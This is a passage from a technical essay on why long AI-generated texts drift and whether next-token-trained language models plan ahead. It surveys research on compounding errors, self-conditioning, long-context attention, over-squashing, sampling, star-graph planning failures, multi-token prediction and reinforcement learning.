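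A further experiment casts some doubt on the zeros. The researchers let each model maximise profit for 15 steps, then changed the instruction to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. A model that mostly continues the pattern in its own transcript will look steady as long as that pattern is correct, but will go wrong when it inherits a bad transcript or the goal changes, as these models did. They may therefore have gone 30 steps without drift more because they were continuing their earlier text than because they were following the goal.

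### Long tasks and long proofs

AI systems can manage very long pieces of work, which the findings above would not lead one to expect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures what it calls a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons had doubled every four months in the original results. It reports that the update added tasks that take humans far longer and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially.

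Time horizons measure how difficult tasks are for humans, not how long the model worked or how much text it kept consistent. Their exact values are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times hardly changed the rate of doubling, but that a systematic error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 10 hours, for example, could be anywhere from 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

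Mathematical proofs are a stricter test than essays, because a single invalid step is enough to break a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. All of these proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AI systems can now sustain very long arguments, at least where a program can check them.

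Models seem weaker on tasks where nothing can check their work. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than humans when METR had them score philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Scoring arguments doesn't show whether a model can keep to one, but writing a long essay requires both skills.

### Why this doesn't reveal an internal plan

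Systems that finish long tasks or research-level proofs usually work with notes, tools and automatic checks, which can do much to keep them on course. Their success therefore doesn't show that the model had the whole argument in its hidden states from early on.

If a model got each step of a 100-step proof wrong 5% of the time, it would produce a flawless proof in about 0.6% of attempts. If a checker rejected every wrong step and the model had up to three tries at each, the chance of success would rise to nearly 99%. The checker would achieve this without improving the model or adding anything to its hidden states.

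A checker can reject an invalid step, but countless valid steps lead nowhere, so something else has to pick the useful ones. That could be an internal plan or a written one, such as a list of intermediate results in a file that the model rereads as it works. Or the system might try many routes and keep the one that succeeds, without having known at the start where the proof was heading. The statement of the theorem also stays in the text, so the model can look up its goal at any point.

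In the stock-trading experiments, a different transcript was enough to change what several models did, even though their instructions stayed the same. If a bad transcript can pull a model off course, good notes can presumably keep it on course.

Removing the notes and the checker would show how much a system depends on them. If the system then lost the thread, its plan was probably in the notes. If it kept to the argument, the model might have an internal plan, or it might be following habits from its training, such as opening an essay with a claim and ending with proposals.

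## Why does a long text drift?

The best-known explanation for drift is that small errors add up. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University, set it out in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. Suppose every token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

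$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are doomed, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Compounding error is only one possible cause of drift. Models also perform worse after their own mistakes and have trouble using earlier text, and random sampling at each step can cause drift by itself.

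### Do errors compound?

The algebra is right, but the result depends almost entirely on $e$, and LeCun's slide gives no value for it. If $e$ is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is as likely to be right as a 100-token answer is when $e$ is 1%. In Li and colleagues' test of long stories, GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,000 words, or perhaps 12,000 tokens, with one reported contradiction in every eleven stories, or roughly one per 130,000 tokens. Contradictions aren't the only way to go wrong, and the checker missed many of them. But if 1% of tokens took a story permanently off course, 95% of the stories would have done so within the first 300 tokens.

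In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists three doubtful assumptions behind the formula: that $e$ is the same at every position, that errors are independent of each other, and that nothing can undo them.

Tokens clearly differ in how much depends on them. An essay can survive a clumsy adjective more easily than a missing "not". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore separate $k$ key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant text or general knowledge, from the rest, which the nearby words largely settle:

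$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-a)^k\,(1-b)^{n-k}$$

Here $a$ is the error rate for key tokens and $b$ is the much lower rate for the others.

Fang and colleagues, cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. In a 1,000-token text, that would be 90 tokens. If the model got each of those wrong 1% of the time and made no errors on the others, the whole text would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of being wrong.

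This is a big improvement, but if 9% of tokens are key at every length, the chance of a correct text still shrinks exponentially towards zero, only eleven times more slowly. To avoid that, Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that key tokens become rarer as a text grows, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. They present this as a hypothesis and have no experiment of their own to support it. It seems plausible for a text that elaborates one thesis, but less so for one that makes new claims on every page.

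### What if the text can recover?

A model that writes one token at a time can't delete a mistake, but it can correct it later in the text. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model reasoning in text can write down a wrong answer, revise it and end up with the right one. Similarly, a model that digresses in an essay can return to the subject.

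Miranda suggests a model with two states, on course and off course, and some chance of recovering at each step. Call that chance $r$, and let $x_t$ be the share of texts that are off course at step $t$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t(1-r) + (1-x_t)\,e$$

Some of the stray texts come back, and some of the others go astray. In the long run the two flows balance, which happens when

$$x = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, the share of texts that are off course rises to about 5% over the first 20 steps or so, then stays there however long the texts get. A detour lasts five steps on average. With no recovery, 63% of texts would be off course after 100 steps, and eventually all of them would be.

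Recovery doesn't change the chance of a flawless text, which is still 37% after 100 steps. That chance is what matters for a proof that nobody repairs, but readers can forgive an essay that strays and then recovers.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. If $r$ were 0.001, 91% of texts would be off course in the long run. That share depends heavily on how readily models recover, which seems to vary a lot. The models that Laban and colleagues tested rarely recovered from a wrong turn early in a conversation. In the stock-trading simulation, GPT-5.1 recovered from a bad transcript but Qwen3-235B didn't.

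### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors may not be independent, and one mistake could make later ones more likely. Teacher forcing trains a model only to continue correct text, so the model may be less reliable when it continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) borrows a result from research on imitation learning. If a model makes an average error of $\epsilon$ per step on correct text, its total error over $T$ steps of its own text lies between $\epsilon T$ and $\epsilon T^2$. The lower figure assumes that errors don't affect each other, and the upper one is the worst case, in which they keep making later errors more likely. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the range runs from one error to 100, which is too wide to show how much errors compound in practice.

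*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches what the growth might look like. If each earlier error adds a little to the chance of failure, the failure rate at step $t$ is approximately

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the failure rate after a correct history and $c$ measures the influence of past errors. With $\bar{q} = 1\%$ and $c = 0.02$, the rate reaches 7% by step 100. The formula illustrates the idea, but nobody has fitted it to data.

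Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect directly, using a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. A turn counted as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so a single slip didn't automatically spoil all later scores.

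Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this part of the study, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have dropped below even until turn 69.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more and more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion weights, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect. But even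 these models did worse as the share of errors in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and making models larger did not reduce it.

A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Andreas's network picked up the type of author from the first few tokens and kept writing as that author. In the same way, a model given a page of wrong sums would probably continue as an author who can't add.

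Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the models tested. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removes earlier reasoning from the history, so the model works out each turn afresh. They couldn't tell which mattered more. Neither prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps nor telling it to recheck its earlier totals removed the effect.

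Deleting older turns helped models without reasoning. That works for a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs to continue. It is harder to do with an essay, because the conclusion depends on what the earlier pages argued.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps if its errors were independent and it never corrected them. All these models date from 2025 or the last weeks of 2024.

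It is uncertain how much of this carries over to prose. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion. But in Li and colleagues' stories, one contradiction didn't usually seem to lead to others. Perhaps this is because a wrong sum is visibly wrong, whereas a contradiction on page 20 looks normal unless the model connects it with page 10.

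### Trouble using earlier text

Even with a perfect history, the smaller models in the adding task got worse as the conversation grew. One explanation is that attention weights add up to one, so every new token competes with all the earlier ones. Suppose the token that matters has a matching score 5 points higher than every other token's, which gives it 148 times the weight of any other. Among 100 tokens, it gets 60% of the attention. Among 10,000, it gets 1.5%, and it would need a lead of 9.6 points to get back to 60%. A model can learn to produce larger leads, but only up to a point. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention can't stay sharply focused once a text is long enough.

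How well a model uses information also depends on where it appears in the text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10 to 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that passage came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%. At worst, its accuracy was below the 56% it achieved from memory, with no passages at all.

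*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found a somewhat different pattern. Models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did worse with the beginning than with the middle. They might therefore have trouble using a thesis stated on the first page of a long text.

In the contradictory stories, the average position of the contradicted statements isn't evidence for or against the middle effect. For errors in dates and times, the original statement was on average a little under halfway through the text that existed when the model contradicted it, but statements scattered at random would have about the same average position.

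Models can perform worse on longer inputs even when they can find the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Even with perfect retrieval of all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. It still fell when that information was placed right before the question. As a remedy, the paper proposes having the model recite the relevant passages before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

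Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) also found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, became less reliable on simple tasks as the input grew. Chroma has an interest in that result because it sells software for selecting what goes into a model's context. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) questioned models about made-up leases and business reports. All eleven models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 200,000 tokens did worse with the longer input, by 11 to 56 points out of 100.

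Those overall scores exaggerate the effect for some models. The longer input held 637 documents instead of 110, so questions that required adding things up across documents also became harder. On questions about a single document, which make a fairer comparison, Qwen3-Next-80B fell only from 91.4% to 88.8%, while GLM-4.6 fell from 93.6% to 47.3%.

The differences between models were just as large in 2026. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long text, surrounded by other maths problems with worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor scored 32 points lower in the middle than at the end. For three other new models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, the two scores differed by at most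 four points, which is within the noise for 50 problems.

When the surrounding problems came without solutions, however, all four of the newer models did worse on problems in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. Most of the errors seem to come from answering the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. With a shorter text of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their normal score, so they could still do the maths but had trouble keeping track of which problem to solve.

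Fading access and forgetting don't always occur together. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of long coding conversations, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got much worse as the conversation grew past 100,000 tokens. Cutting the context, even down to 10,000 tokens, improved Claude 4 Sonnet's performance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up fairly well as the conversation grew, but they still showed forgetting.

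These tests mostly measure how well a model reads text that someone else supplied, so they may not predict exactly how it handles an essay it is writing itself.

### Information lost on the way up

Information from earlier text has to travel up through the layers to the current position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that distinctions can disappear along the way.

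Researchers compared two inputs that are identical except that one repeats its last token once more, such as a string of 1s and the same string with an extra 1. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the final hidden states for the two inputs get closer and closer as the strings grow. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two states become identical and the model has to give the same answer to both. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference had nearly vanished at around 50 repeated digits.

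The problem also shows up in behaviour. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a long row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. When the row reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better at naming the first digit when the zero was at the front.

A model doesn't necessarily lose the beginning of a text first, because information only moves forwards and a token near the beginning has many routes to the final position. Its information can move there directly in one layer, or pass through tokens in between in different layers. In a 40-layer model, the last token has one route to the top, the one before it has 40, and the one before that has 820. Barbero and colleagues prove that these routes, weighted by attention, limit how strongly a token can affect the output. Having many routes doesn't guarantee that the information gets through, but on this account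 an opening thesis isn't at a structural disadvantage. If models make too little use of it, the cause is more likely how they have learned to distribute their attention.

The collapse should be less severe in ordinary prose than in rows of ones. In Gemma, varying the digits delayed it, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. The loss also affects only the summary used for one prediction, because the earlier hidden states stay in the cache.

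Models also seem to learn a partial defence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, by Barbero and colleagues, examines why models put most of their attention on a marker at the start of the text that carries almost no information. In Llama 3.1 405B, the marker gets almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt. Because the marker adds so little, attending to it lets a layer leave a hidden state mostly unchanged instead of blending in the rest of the text. When the researchers removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input and changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the hidden states than it did with the marker in place. The marker therefore helps keep tokens distinct, but each token takes in less of the surrounding text.

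### Repetition or wandering

Decoding, the way words are chosen from a model's probabilities, can also make a text drift, even if the probabilities are good. The classic account is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019), which studied GPT-2. Always choosing highly probable text tended to make GPT-2 repeat the same phrases, and each repetition made the next one more probable. Sampling from the full list of probabilities stopped the loops but made the text incoherent.

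Text produced by pure sampling drifts because sampling occasionally draws a very poor token, and a long text gives it many chances to do so. In the "accountant" example, the unsuitable "not" had a probability of 1.9%. If every step carried the same risk, a 100-token passage would contain at least one bad token 85% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut this to about 8%, but would also make the text more prone to loops.

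Holtzman and colleagues proposed a compromise called nucleus sampling, or top-p. The program keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 95%, and draws only from those. In the example, "an", "a" and "the" add up to 98%, so the program drops "not". This leaves very few candidates when most of the probability is on a few words, and many when a lot of continuations are reasonable.

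Sampling explains some famous failures, but not most of the ones described above. GPT-3 drifted from sour lemonade to the cremation business when its output was sampled, but not under greedy decoding. Sinha and colleagues, however, found the same decline in the adding task at a temperature of zero.

### Would a perfect plan prevent drift?

In the adding task, the models didn't need to work out a plan, because the prompt contained the instructions and each new word indicated which number to add next. They still failed after a few turns. So a model can go wrong because it carries out a good plan badly, and its output then looks much like that of a model with no plan.

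Even a perfect internal plan would be open to the same problems. If the plan formed at token 50, the model would have to retrieve it by attention, in competition with thousands of later tokens, and it could fade or get mixed up with other material just as a written sentence can. Sampling could still draw a word that doesn't fit the plan, which might lead the model to form a different one. Self-conditioning could have the same effect on a larger scale, because once a text has begun to ramble, the model could predict more rambling, as it would for a text by a rambling writer.

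A plan should help a model recover from a detour more than it helps the model avoid one, because recovery requires something to return to. A text that wanders off and never comes back is therefore somewhat better evidence against a plan than one that wanders and returns. But drift alone can't show that a plan is absent, because the model may have had one that it could no longer retrieve. Recovery isn't conclusive either, because a model without a plan can sometimes get back on course by rereading the title.

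## Does training on the next word teach planning?

In principle, a next-word predictor can write anything a person can. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that got the probability of every next word right would produce essays that hold together as often as human essays do, including essays that need planning. So the training objective doesn't rule out planning. But no real model is that accurate, and a model might reach a low average error without learning to look ahead.

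### How looking ahead can pay

Some next tokens depend on later ones. A model that has already computed "accountant" will predict the "an" before it better than a model that hasn't, so training strengthens whatever computation produced "accountant" early.

Training also rewards foresight less directly, through attention. After each batch of text, the training algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would have changed the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The prediction at token 60 depends partly on the hidden states at token 50, so the error at token 60 also changes how the model computes those earlier states. If $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the total adjustment follows

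$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while those with $j > i$ make position $i$ more useful to later positions, even if its own prediction gets slightly worse.

Neither effect rewards a model for choosing an opening that makes the rest of an essay easier to write, because under teacher forcing the text is fixed in advance. The model can only learn to anticipate how the human author's text will continue. When it later writes by itself, its own predictions determine what comes next, so that anticipation may work much like a plan.

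### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to measure how much models prepare for later tokens. They distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help with later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that only later tokens need. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

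To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by removing all the terms with $j > i$. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states for the benefit of later tokens. The model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training doesn't encourage pre-caching. The myopia gap, which is the difference in error between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

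The first experiment used an artificial task that practically requires pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number $x$, but occasionally it must give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can hardly compute ten sines at once when the request comes, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. Ordinary training produced this solution even when requests were so rare that about 90% of the stored sines were never used, and probes could read each number's sine from the hidden state at its own position. The ordinary models' error was between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models' was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

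The gap was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, both ways. The ordinary model had an error of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A third model, given only the current token, had an error of 5.33. So the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training didn't reward preparing for later tokens. Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. When a model was trained solely to predict the next token, using earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, its error was 3.26, only slightly below 3.28.

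Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million weights up. But the Pythia models had already been through ordinary training, so the myopic versions had to adapt to a new training method in a fairly short time. Some of the growth in the gap might be because larger models had more to relearn.

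These results are weak evidence against internal plans, for two reasons. All the training texts were 64 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph, so the experiment could hardly have detected preparation for a conclusion several pages away. Also, a plan doesn't have to involve pre-caching. When a model represents "accountant" at the word "is", the representation helps it choose "an" immediately, which makes it a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense, but it is still an internal plan. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that Wu and colleagues' definition concerns representations that don't help with the next token.

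### A graph with one hard step

A better-known argument is that next-token training can fail to teach foresight even when a task requires it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a star graph, in which separate arms lead outwards from a centre. The model gets the centre, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the links, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

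Suppose a graph has two arms that start at node 7, one running 7 → 3 → 12 → 40 and the other 7 → 25 → 8 → 61. If the goal is 61, the answer is "7, 25, 8, 61". Only the step from 7 to 25 requires foresight, because both 3 and 25 are next to 7. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from 61 to 8, and then from 8 to 25.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it is learning to predict 8, the correct 25 is already in its input, so it only has to find the link that starts at 25. It can predict 61 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The cheat doesn't work for the first step, because two links start at 7.

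The first step could still teach the model to work backwards, but by now it is the only part of the answer with any error left to learn from. Predicting it correctly takes a chain of lookups, and getting one lookup wrong usually makes the result no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the right combination among 100,000, with nothing to show whether it was getting closer. If the model had been unable to copy from the answer, learning to predict 8 would have taught it one of the lookups separately.

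This also explains how the failure fits with Wu and colleagues' account. Errors at later tokens can train earlier hidden states, but once the shortcut predicts every later token perfectly, no later errors remain to help the model learn the first step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs for each shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, did no better than picking an arm at random:

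| Arms | Nodes on the path | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In the last column, GPT-2 Large learned to write the path from the goal to the centre, which requires no foresight. Its near-perfect scores show that it could handle the lookups. In teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the correct answer in the model's input, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some graphs and failed completely on others, and it mostly failed for small models trained from scratch. Where it worked, the model learned the nodes near the goal first and then the earlier ones, as expected if it was working backwards. To get the first node right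 by working backwards, it must have had the rest of the path in its hidden states before writing anything.

Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models with ordinary training followed that arm to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 arms, where the models hadn't learned even the shortcut. And when GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, with no path after it to copy from, it scored 18.9% on five arms. So the shortcut does its harm by removing the help that the later steps would have given, not by making the first step harder.

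### A failure to learn

The failure on the star graph differs from the compounding errors that LeCun described. LeCun's argument assumes a model that is nearly always right at each step but eventually goes wrong because there are many steps. On the star graph, the model goes wrong at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, a small transformer wrote the rest of the path nearly perfectly, even when the path had 40 nodes.

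The remedies differ too. If a model has learned a good plan and slips while carrying it out, a checker can catch the slip and return the model to its plan. On the star graph, the model has no plan to return to. A checker could still reject wrong paths until the model happened to pick the right arm, which would take about five tries on average with five arms. But this trial and error would be impractical in a task with thousands of possible openings.

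Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same structure. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, and the reader learns only later that Bob was a double agent. The author had to decide that Bob was a double agent before writing the betrayal. But in the training text the betrayal comes first, so a model can learn to predict the revelation as a plausible explanation of it. The model might then write arbitrary twists and explain them afterwards.

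Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that this is a conjecture and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text. There are two reasons to doubt that it would be as severe there. First, the shortcut on the star graph is perfect, whereas the first half of an essay never fully determines the second, so some error always remains for the model to learn from. Second, looking a short way ahead is easier. They note that a model can readily learn the task when only one node lies between the centre and the goal, and choosing "an" before "accountant" looks more like that case than like a path of 20 nodes.

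Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, removed the perfect shortcut by using a tree that branches at every node on the way to the goal, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training had stayed at 50% accuracy on star graphs with two arms however much data they added, but it began to work on trees, where its accuracy rose with more data and larger models. Next-token training can therefore teach some planning, at least when every step requires it.

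Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on more open-ended tasks in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. One task is modelled on riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers", the last word, before choosing "shoes" and "spies". In the abstract version, a model learns a network of parents and children, then has to produce new combinations of two siblings followed by their parent.

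Choosing the parent first makes this simple, because the model then only has to know which children belong to which parent. A next-token learner instead learns to name the parent that two visible siblings share, a shortcut that leaves it to learn pair by pair which siblings go together. With $m$ parents and $n$ children each, Nagarajan and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of $mn^2$ examples instead of $mn$, or about 100 times as much data when each parent has 100 children. They describe this as inefficient learning, unlike the complete breakdown on the star graph. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, so inefficiency is a less serious obstacle than complete failure, though it could still matter for kinds of planning that are rare in the data.

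### Predicting more of the future

If shortcuts are the problem, one remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer several parallel output layers. Using the same hidden state, one layer predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. After training, the model can run without the extra layers and generate one token at a time as usual.

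In the example with two arms, a model trained to predict two tokens at once has to predict both 25 and 8 when it has seen only 7. It can't find 8 by looking up what follows 25, because 25 isn't in its input yet. The easiest way to find 8 is to look up what comes before 61. The model can then look up what comes before 8 to find 25, which is the step that ordinary training failed to teach.

Huang and colleagues found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy on two-armed star graphs from 50% to 100%, given 500,000 training examples. In a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that training leads the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before the goal. They saw a similar pattern in an eight-layer model on graphs with five arms.

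The gains on other puzzles varied widely. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token training to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens. In 3-SAT, where it has to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. All these models wrote one token at a time when tested, and changing only their training was enough to produce planning. This is good evidence against the claim that writing one token at a time prevents planning.

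Nagarajan and colleagues scored Gemma 2B, a small Google model, by the share of its outputs that were valid, new and different from one another. A form of teacherless training raised the score nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved finding connections in a network. In a preliminary test on summarising news articles, however, the larger models' summaries became only slightly more varied.

The benefits are also smaller on ordinary training data. Gloeckle and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved 12% more problems on one coding test and 17% more on another than a next-token model of the same size, but their small models did worse than next-token models. They also trained models with 7 billion weights on natural language. On standard multiple-choice tests, predicting two tokens at once made no difference and predicting four slightly lowered scores. Summaries improved,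 but by less as the training data grew. On maths problems, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but was behind it after 500 billion.

Some large models use the method anyway. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 among them. It notes that the extra predictions can also make a model write faster, so the method's adoption doesn't necessarily mean it improves planning. Better answers don't prove that the model represents the task better, either. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that models trained this way may still learn shortcuts that bypass the underlying rules.

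The main limitation of multi-token prediction for long arguments is its small window, since four tokens amount to about three words. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) points out that a long enough document will always exceed any fixed window. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore had models predict a summary of the text still to come. One version of the summary is an unordered list of the words that will appear, and the other comes from a second model that reads the text from right to left. They report better results in maths, reasoning and coding than with either next-token or multi-token training, in models with 3 and 8 billion weights. This method comes closer to rewarding a model for representing where a whole text is going, but the tests don't measure whether an essay keeps to its thesis.

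Another option is to train the model to predict its own next hidden state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way solved every star graph tested, while models trained with multi-token methods failed on some. The multi-token methods also made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

### Does reinforcement learning add pressure to plan?

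Reinforcement learning removes one limitation of teacher forcing. It scores a whole answer that the model wrote itself, so training can reward an early choice for how the answer turns out. It is therefore reasonable to expect this training to encourage planning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan were sceptical that reinforcement learning would help. They argued that its weight adjustments amount to teacher forcing on the model's own answers. On the star graph, a model that guesses among five arms would be right a fifth of the time, and rewarding those answers would mean training it on correct paths, which had already failed. They also doubted that a model could discover a good plan from feedback alone if it gave that plan almost no probability.

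Later experiments partly support the second doubt. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) measured the probability that models assigned to the target output before reinforcement learning began. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, and its training succeeded after a delay. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B started at 0.3%, and its training largely failed, even with more frequent rewards. Because the models also differ in size, the starting probability may not fully explain the results.

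*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning can make a rare ability common. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on school maths problems, only 5% of which came with long worked solutions. Next-word training improved its accuracy up to a point. Reinforcement learning then made long answers increasingly likely, until the model consistently wrote correct solutions in the style of that 5%. The paper suggests that the rapid early gains came from amplifying what was already in the training data, and that later gains went beyond that data.

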